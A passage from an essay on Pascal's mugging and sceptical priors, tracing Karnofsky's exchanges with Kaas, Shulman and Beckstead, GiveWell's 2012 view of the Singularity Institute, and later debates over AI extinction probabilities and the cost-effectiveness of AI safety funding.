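Karnofsky's own model follows the same logic. Kaas calculated that when an estimate's error equals its size, the estimate is only about 1.65 times as likely if the true value matches it as if the true value is zero, however large the estimate is. The prior far outweighs this evidence, because a bell curve makes a value ten standard deviations out more than 10^21 times less likely than zero.

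In a comment on GiveWell's November post, Karnofsky said he thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. His intuition was that any reasonable prior that met this condition would preserve his broad conclusions, and that any prior that did not would have "major strange and problematic implications". He said he had not proved this.

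A lognormal prior shows that the condition isn't sufficient. Its tail falls faster than any power of X, but the downturn still disappears when a claim's error is a fixed number of orders of magnitude, because L is no longer constant. An estimate of a trillion that is reliable to within a factor of a thousand is very strong evidence that the true value is large. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore requires both a sceptical prior and evidence that stays weak as the claim grows, such as a mugger's unsupported promise.

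### The lognormal version

To apply Karnofsky's model to logarithms, suppose that the natural logarithm of an act's value has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim has a logarithm of X with an error of X. After the adjustment, the logarithm has a mean of X/(X² + 1) and a variance of X²/(X² + 1). The expected value of a lognormal quantity is e raised to the mean of its logarithm plus half the variance, which gives

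exp[(X + X²/2)/(X² + 1)].

| Logarithm of the claim (X) | Claim, as a multiple of the median act's value | Expected value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.12 |
| 1.6 | 5 | 2.25 (the peak) |
| 5 | 150 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1.81 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.65 |

The limit of 1.65 is the prior's mean, so an enormous claim leaves the listener's expectation where it was before the mugger spoke. Guy Srinivasan had pointed out, and Kaas repeated, that averaging the logarithms and converting back understates the expected value. Here that shortcut gives exp[X/(X² + 1)], which peaks at 1.65 and then falls toward 1. Correcting it raises the curve, but the curve still falls after its peak. A wider prior raises the curve further. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, as in David Barry's wide prior for charities, the curve peaks at about 22 times the median value, for a claim of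 about 470 times the median, and then falls to about 14 times the median.

### A prior that fails the condition

In 2007, Yudkowsky worried about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives a hypothesis a prior probability of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A very short program can generate 3^^^3. Even if adding that number to the mugger's story took 1,000 bits, the probability would fall by a factor of about 10^301, which is negligible next to the increase in N. Kaas noted that most numbers of this size have no short program, and so have negligible probabilities, but the few that do dominate the calculation.

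A person can dismiss the mugger, but Yudkowsky feared that an AI built on this kind of reasoning would follow the calculation. He considered penalizing hypotheses that require a lot of computing time or memory. That would block the mugging, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which takes much less computation than real galaxies.

### What the other answers cost

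Some readers of Yudkowsky's post thought the possible good and harm from paying the mugger would cancel out, since paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance would suggest. With 3^^^^3 lives in the calculation, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities is enough to determine the result.

A bounded utility function limits how good or bad any outcome can be, so a mugger cannot promise enough to make up for a sufficiently small probability. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, thought that such a bound might be appropriate but that it did not solve the problem. He wanted to refuse the mugger and still pay $1 for a reliable 10/N probability of saving N lives, however large N is. If the limit were equivalent to a trillion lives, a reliable 10 in 10^20 chance of saving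 10^20 people would save ten people on average but be worth at most a ten-millionth of a life.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty based on how few people can be in a position of great influence. If the fate of N people rests on one person's choice, someone who knows nothing else about their own place in the world has only about a 1 in N chance of being that person. The prior p is then roughly 1/N, so after evidence with likelihood ratio L, the expected number of lives at stake, pLN, is roughly L. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million would justify acting as if about a million lives were at stake, whether the mugger said 3^^^3 or any larger number.

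In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) described how someone who gives a probability below 1 in a googolplex (10 to the power of 10^100) to a stranger's offer to save a googolplex lives should apparently go on disbelieving it even after the stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Kaas imagined a magic coin that always lands heads if the claim is true and is otherwise fair. About 50 heads in a row would overcome a prior of one in a quadrillion, but nobody could flip enough heads to overcome a prior of 1 in 3^^^3. Under Hanson's penalty, the person would at least act on the evidence while disbelieving the claim. Under a prior that falls faster than 1/N, as Karnofsky's does, any fixed amount of evidence would fail to change even the person's actions once the claim is large enough. Kaas also pointed out that Hanson's penalty solves the problem only for someone certain of it.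 A 1% chance that the reasoning behind the penalty is mistaken restores the mugging, with 1% of the expected value it had without the penalty.

The remaining option is to accept that one should pay. Hayden Wilkinson defended a general version of this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Fanaticism here means that any guaranteed modest good is worse than any nonzero chance of a large enough finite prize. The main argument for it is that giving up 1% of one's chance of a prize seems worthwhile if the prize becomes a thousand times larger. About 3,700 such trades reduce certainty to the 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that Pascal gave the mugger, and someone who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade was a mistake.

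Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky in 2011, and Teruji Thomas turned this into a trilemma in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). A theory of how to value risky prospects must do at least one of three things. It can be reckless, giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of something large enough. It can be timid, sometimes passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

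Karnofsky's willingness to pay for a reliable 10/N chance puts him on the reckless side. He objected to the mugger's probability, and would have accepted the bet if he had good reason to trust the odds. His position therefore avoids the problems of timidity, but leaves him exposed to muggings with realistic odds. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, described one in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint. The mugging relies on plausible facts rather than magic. These facts concern the long-term future and the realistic, though minute, chance that an everyday act will affect it.

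In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continued Bostrom's dialogue to see whether Pascal could protect himself by planning for his own mistakes. In the simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, and Pascal can't tell which kind he faces any better than by chance. Whatever he guesses, the true chance is therefore the average, about 5 × 10^−17. If he guesses 10^−16, a mugger can offer him an apparent 50% profit by promising 1.5 × 10^16 happy days. That promise is really worth about 0.75 of a day, less than the one day his money is worth, so he should plan to refuse muggers who seem more honest. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger must promise 1.5 × 10^20 days to offer the same apparent profit. That promise is really worth about 7,500 days, so he should plan to pay muggers who seem less honest.

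In Russell's more realistic models, the discount for error is larger but always finite, so some offer is still large enough to outweigh it. The errors he models affect only the probability, and they don't grow when the mugger raises the reward. Karnofsky gets a different result because he applies the error to the whole expected value and lets it grow with the size of the claimed reward.

### Choosing a prior by its consequences

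Kaas objected that a probability "has to come from a model of the world", and that nobody can choose one on the grounds that it leads to reasonable-sounding decisions. Karnofsky thought the decisions were evidence about the prior. In August he had written on GiveWell's blog that a weak prior leads to absurd conclusions such as paying the mugger, and that when an argument conflicts with common sense, its implications may lie well outside what his experience leads him to expect. He later told Kaas much the same thing, calling the mugging the kind of absurdity he would expect from an insufficiently sceptical prior.

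This argument has some merit, since people's reactions to muggers draw on experience that they can't easily list. But that experience is of ordinary liars and modest claims. It supports giving a mugger's story a very low probability, but it is little evidence of how fast that probability should fall between a claim of 10^20 and one of 10^40. Many priors, as well as bounded utility, lead to the same refusal to pay, so we can't tell from the refusal which of them is right.

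By 2014 Karnofsky wanted an answer that didn't rest on tiny probabilities. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* he proposed that people estimate an action's value using several models of the world, and give less weight to the models whose estimates might change most if the models were improved. His example was a donation said to save 10^50 lives. With a guessed probability of one in a million, the expected value is 10^44 lives. But someone who has no idea whether an improved model would estimate almost zero or 10^49 has learned very little, and should stay close to what they already expected of donations in general.

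Karnofsky used medians in his example because very heavy-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. He said the qualitative points also applied to means, but he had not constructed a realistic example. Whether they apply to means depends on his 2011 condition. Suppose the prior puts an action's value at 1 or more, and the estimate rules out only values above 10^49. If the chance of exceeding X falls as X^−1.5, the median is 1.6 and the mean is 3. If it falls as X^−0.5, the median is only 4, but the mean is about 3 × 10^24. A donor who maximizes expected value acts on the mean, so an uninformative estimate is harmless only if the prior's tail was already thin enough.

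### Limiting the weight of one argument

Karnofsky gave a less formal defence in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking breaks a decision into questions, takes the best guess on each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. Cluster thinking considers the decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of each according to how robust it is. Karnofsky loosely defined robustness as the chance that a view would stay the same if he had more information, perspectives or intelligence.

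Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonization. In his illustration of sequence thinking, the donor halves the vaccine estimate twice, once for possible errors and once for doubts about the organisation. The donor cuts the space estimate by 95% for its speculative inputs, then by a further 75%, 80% and 95% to account for the organisation, expert opinion and the track record of similar charities. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. A cluster thinker counts the high estimate as one weak point in the space charity's favour and gives more weight to expert opinion and track record, so the decision would be the same even if the estimate were a million times higher.

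Karnofsky's main argument for cluster thinking was that one missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation. Hanson had argued for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, from ten propositions that he gave probabilities of 50–80% each. If the right figure for one of them is 1 in 100,000, the result is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Karnofsky added that successful forecasting systems generally combine several models and prevent any one of them from dominating. If one component differed from the others by a factor of 10^10, the system's designers would suspect a coding error.

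Karnofsky admitted that capping an argument's influence can look strange, because it can give "Charity A seems like the better organization" the same weight as "Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important". He had no formula for setting the caps. He regarded both styles of thinking as approximations to an ideal. He preferred sequence thinking for generating ideas and for discussion, partly because it lets an extreme factor lead to a surprising conclusion that may be right.

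Cluster thinking treats the expected value calculation for the mugger's offer as one very fragile perspective and weighs it against firmer ones, such as the poor record of giving money to strangers who make threats. This doesn't require a view about how quickly the prior falls between 10^20 and 3^^^3, and it lets evidence change the decision. Karnofsky said that the way to change his mind was to reduce the uncertainty of an argument, so a mugger who could work miracles on demand would give him a reason to listen, but promising a larger number would not.

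## The Singularity Institute and giving to reduce AI risk

The Singularity Institute was a small charity that tried to prevent a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence far more capable than people. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some of its supporters made a version of the mugger's argument that didn't involve magic. They told Karnofsky that even if the Institute's arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, its goal was important enough to make it a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success".

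In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky said he would pay to avert even a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the figure. But he was not comfortable putting the Institute's chance of success above any threshold, even 10^−(3^^^^3). He added that anyone confident that the chance was above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion.

Earlier in the same discussion, Beckstead had argued that small individual chances are normal in any large collective effort. A voter in some swing states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but people don't generally consider voting a mugging. He reasoned that a 1 in 10 million chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is also worth taking seriously. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could achieve this expected cut of one in a billion. With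 about 7 billion people then alive, such a cut would save seven of them on average, and a donor could save seven lives for $7,000 at GiveWell's bar for health charities. Beckstead's comparison shows that a tiny chance need not be a mugging, but his figure makes the Institute's cause a better buy than bed nets only if future generations count for a great deal.

### The 2012 evaluation

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. He called the tiny-probability argument a form of Pascal's mugging and cited his two 2011 posts as his reasons for rejecting it. He pointed out that the Institute's most prominent figures, Yudkowsky and its former president Michael Vassar, rejected it too. Yudkowsky had told colleagues in 2011 that they shouldn't bother if they couldn't argue for a medium probability of a large impact,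 a standard he believed AI met.

Karnofsky's other objections did not depend on the size of the stakes. He thought that building an AI to pursue a goal would probably end in disaster even if its designers had proved the goal safe. He also thought that the Institute neglected the safer option of "tool" AI, which reports its calculations without acting on them, and that the Institute's picture of the future was too specific to be likely. Finally, he doubted the Institute's competence, citing its weak arguments, its lack of impressive endorsements and the theft of $118,803 in a year when its budget was $541,080.

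If the objections to the theory are right, they also weaken the tiny-probability argument. Karnofsky expected the Institute's work to have no effect, but thought that any effect would increase the danger. A small chance of saving the world is no reason to give if the work is equally likely to help destroy it. He still called reducing global catastrophic risks a "relatively high-potential cause", and advised donors committed to it to set money aside for better organisations.

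Some of the Institute's supporters had never relied on tiny probabilities. In an exchange published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He also gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, which Karnofsky said did not sound unreasonable. They disagreed about whether anyone could usefully prepare for it. Karnofsky compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed, and expected specialised AI tools to make that work obsolete. Amodei, who joined their call, suspected that the Institute's distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply.

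Tallinn answered that Karnofsky's own forecast depended on several guesses all being right. The first human-level AI would have to be a tool, have no side effects, and be impossible to use to build a more dangerous kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of all three at less than 10%. A year later, Karnofsky made the same objection to the Institute's scenario, and it is fair in both cases.

### The Charity Doomsday Argument

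Rejecting the tiny-probability argument left open whether Karnofsky's prior also ruled out better arguments for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future). In a comment on GiveWell's November post, Shulman argued that a normally distributed prior did rule them out, and that this had absurd results.

His example was asteroid tracking. For a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades, astronomers had located 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, such work protects an enormous number of lives at very little cost, so some charitable projects are immensely effective. But under a normal prior, there is almost no chance that any project is that effective. Anyone who holds this prior must therefore conclude that humanity is almost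 certainly heading for early extinction, stagnation or some other limited future.

Shulman called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and meant it to refute the prior, since nobody can learn the fate of the species from intuitions about charity. He added that someone with such a prior who saw spacecraft settle the galaxy would have to conclude that they had gone insane or that a conspiracy had faked the evidence. He thought a lognormal prior had a milder form of the same fault.

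Karnofsky replied that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, and that few of those actions had worked out. He was therefore sceptical of claims like a "1% chance of saving the world". That record gives his scepticism some support, but a short run of failures is weak evidence. If five independent projects each had a 10% chance of a huge success, all five would fail 59% of the time.

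### How much evidence a sceptical prior demands

Steven Kaas developed Shulman's objection in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, which MIRI funded. He agreed that a sceptical prior should lower the estimates for existential risk charities, and asked how extreme that prior had to be to bring their estimates below those for foreign aid. A normal prior makes very high values so improbable that it settles the question before anyone looks at the evidence.

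He then tried a prior that satisfies Karnofsky's condition that the chance of a large impact should fall faster than the impact grows. Suppose every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and the chance of saving at least X lives falls in proportion to X^−1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves 1,000 lives or more per million dollars, and one in a million saves 100,000 or more. A charity 100 times better is 1,000 times rarer, so evidence ten times as strong makes up the difference.

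The difference can be smaller than that, because no probability can exceed 100%. To become 90% sure that a charity belongs to the one-in-1,000 group, a donor needs evidence that is about 9,000 times as likely if the charity belongs to the group as if it doesn't. Evidence of about the same strength raises the probability that a charity belongs to the one-in-a-million group to 0.9%. If a charity in that group is 100 times as valuable, the two bets have the same expected value.

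Kaas thought such evidence could be obtained, since someone who runs into a friend in a foreign country believes it within moments, despite prior odds of billions to one against it. Karnofsky agreed in the comments that a low prior need not be an obstacle. He said that if someone picked a random integer below 10^100 and announced it, hearing it once would raise his probability that it was the number picked from 10^−100 to more than 50%.

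Both examples involve observations that rarely occur unless the claim is true. An argument that a charity will make AI safer is weaker evidence, because intelligent people often produce persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Kaas showed that a reasonable prior allows for an outstanding existential risk charity, but he did not show that any charity had evidence 9,000 times as likely to appear if the charity was outstanding as if it was not.

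### The asteroid and AI estimates

Kaas began with asteroids to give a sense of the possible returns. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. Preventing it for a century would save about 10,000 living people on average, along with a millionth of the value of humanity's future. Ruling out an imminent impact had cost about $100 million. Each $10,000 therefore saved one life and one part in 10^10 of the future, while the same money spent on aid at $1,000 per life would have saved ten people. Asteroid tracking does more good than aid if humanity's whole future is worth more than about ten times the lives of everyone now alive. Kaas assumed that every such impact would cause extinction and that smaller ones would kill nobody, and he expected future programmes to achieve less for the money.

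In a talk at the Institute's Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon gave a far higher estimate for research on AI risk, of eight living people saved per dollar. Kaas noted that this was about 10,000 times better than aid, even without counting future generations, so a donor would need to give the estimate less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right to prefer aid. He acknowledged that one could quibble with the reasoning behind the estimate, and that the comparison was uneven because it set research into what to do against the direct delivery of goods such as bed nets. He guessed that the figure was too high, but not 10,000 times too high.

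Eight lives per dollar is a strong claim. A million dollars would save eight million people, or 0.11% of the world's population at the time, so it would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.11 percentage points. At the same rate, $100 million would cut it by 11 points. The first money spent on a neglected problem might conceivably have that much effect, but the figure comes from one talk, and Karnofsky wanted to test such rough estimates in other ways. One LessWrong commenter thought any reasonable person would consider the claim a case of Pascal's mugging.

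### Flow-through effects

Karnofsky's main answer to Kaas was that his prior concerned how much better one action could be than another, and did not give a tiny probability to any particular event, such as humanity settling the galaxy. He compared action A, which has a 10^−10 chance of saving 10^30 lives, with action B, which has a 50% chance of saving one. Taken literally, these estimates make A 2 × 10^20 times better. But someone might have overestimated A's chance of working, or overlooked B's flow-through effects, the indirect and long-run consequences of helping a person. If saving one life has even a 10^−19 chance of securing the same 10^30 lives, A's advantage drops to about two billion.

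Beckstead had made a similar case in the comments on Kaas's post, arguing that if the prior covers an action's total good, including its effects on the distant future, then ordinary good works can have immense value too. The prior then no longer implies that humanity is doomed, so the Charity Doomsday Argument fails. Beckstead also proposed judging past projects by what well-informed people could have expected at the time. A charitable project's great success does not prove that its expected value was extraordinary beforehand, just as a sharp rise in a share price does not prove that investors could have known the stock was underpriced.

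Kaas had already tried to measure flow-through effects, using a model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which a year's delay in settling space at light speed puts about one galaxy in 6.3 billion permanently out of reach. A year's delay is therefore about as bad as a 1 in 6.3 billion chance of extinction. If a poor country of 100 million people brings settlement forward by a month, each person brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds, which is as valuable as cutting extinction risk by about 1.3 × 10^−19. Aid costing $1 million saves 1,000 such people, which is equivalent to cutting the risk by about 1.3 × 10^−16. On Kaas's figures, spending the same money on asteroid tracking cuts the risk by 10^−8, nearly 80 million times as much.

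That calculation counts only speed. Beckstead also thought that saving lives might make civilisation safer, and a small effect on safety would change the result completely. Aid would match asteroid tracking if each life saved lowered extinction risk by 10^−11. Across the country's 100 million people, that adds up to a tenth of a percentage point, which isn't obviously too much for a large nation to contribute. Matching Salamon's estimate would require the country to reduce the risk by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

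Kaas accepted that economic growth could affect safety, but said it could also speed up dangerous technologies. His stronger argument was that it would be a major coincidence if the best way to save poor people's lives were also the best way to protect the future. Flow-through effects can shrink an astronomical advantage to an ordinary one, but they give no reason to think that aid does more good. Kaas told Beckstead that he, too, no longer considered the advantage astronomical, although he still favoured direct work because so few people were doing it.

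### How Karnofsky came to prioritize AI

Karnofsky came to accept the importance of the distant future. Writing for GiveWell but speaking for himself, he said that most of its impact might come through future generations, which made him more interested in scientific research and in preventing global catastrophes. He was running GiveWell Labs, which looked for giving opportunities of any kind and grew into the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *01 16 2014 conversation on existential risk* (2014), he told Yudkowsky and the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, that half of its brief investigations concerned global catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser answered that these were the ones that "knowably don't matter" if most of the value lies in the far future.

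Open Philanthropy made AI one of its main priorities in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky called the cause an outstanding opportunity because it was extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more "with high robustness".

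Karnofsky (2016) explained his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, and had thought that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He then got to know researchers in the field, saw how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico, but the strong rebuttal he had expected never appeared. A sudden jump in his probability of human-level AI doesn't explain the change, because in 2011 he had already found Tallinn's estimate of 10% within two decades reasonable.

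This was critical inquiry much as he described it in 2011. He had identified a way the case for AI risk could be false, looked for evidence of it in several places and found none. But his sources were not fully independent, since many of them read the same books and attended the same meetings. They also told him more about the size of the danger than about what a grant would achieve. Karnofsky changed his approach in one respect. By 2016 he was practising "hits-based" philanthropy, in which a funder accepts that most grants will fail for the sake of a few great successes. He now wanted a robust case for working on a cause, but didn't need the case for each grant to be as robust.

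His 2021 blog series "The Most Important Century" put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He drew on surveys of AI researchers, comparisons between computers and brains, and the history of economic growth. These sources are more varied than several versions of one spreadsheet, although Open Philanthropy's own staff did some of the work.

The effect of individual grants remained open to dispute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky was asked whether he regretted a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a company that builds AI. Open Philanthropy later funded MIRI, the charity he had declined to recommend in 2012. According to the Longterm Wiki, Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, which Amodei leads.

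Amodei's views changed more. In a 2011 comment on GiveWell's August post, he doubted that he would ever face "a meaningful practical choice" between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that relieved poverty. The existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. He thought that more distant dangers, such as advanced biological weapons, were too poorly understood to do much about, and that once they became clear the military would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them, leaving little for private donors to do. Sinick replied that an effective advocacy group with room for more funding would present exactly the choice he doubted he would face. By November 2026 Amodei was publishing proposals for pacing the development of frontier AI, a danger he had not listed in 2011 and now wanted the world to act on at once.

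### The probabilities in today's dispute

The probabilities people now debate for an AI catastrophe are far higher than the one in Pascal's Mugging. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

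Some writers argue that much lower figures would be enough. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, responding to the sceptic David Thorstad, holds that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes already makes the expected stakes high, so a sceptic has to show that the dangerous scenario is vanishingly unlikely. This argument is sound if the 1% is a floor that would survive further investigation, like the one Karnofsky gave in 2016, but weaker if 1% is just a number that sounds modest. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog invites readers to give a 0.01% chance to an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. This has the same form as the 99.99% discount that Karnofsky rejected in 2011.

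The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on figures like these. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable record or theory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommended measures that would help in many possible futures, such as making institutions more resilient. Their criticism of the forecasts also applies to Karnofsky's 2011 prior, since he admitted that a prior needs a reference class and that people can always dispute which one to use. But a government that declines to state a probability still needs one, because rejecting a costly precaution means judging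 the danger too small to justify it.

Donors know less about how much AI safety work reduces the risk of extinction than about how large that risk is. At Kaas's figure of $1,000 per life, $100 million spent on aid saves 100,000 people. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation, a donor spending the same money on AI safety must lower the chance of extinction by 0.00125 percentage points. That is about 1/300 of the total risk if the superforecasters are right, or about 1/4,000 if the risk is 5%, as the median researcher in the survey thought. These targets differ by a factor of 13, but estimates of what $100 million of safety work achieves could easily differ by far more, and donors can't even be sure that a given grant reduces the risk.
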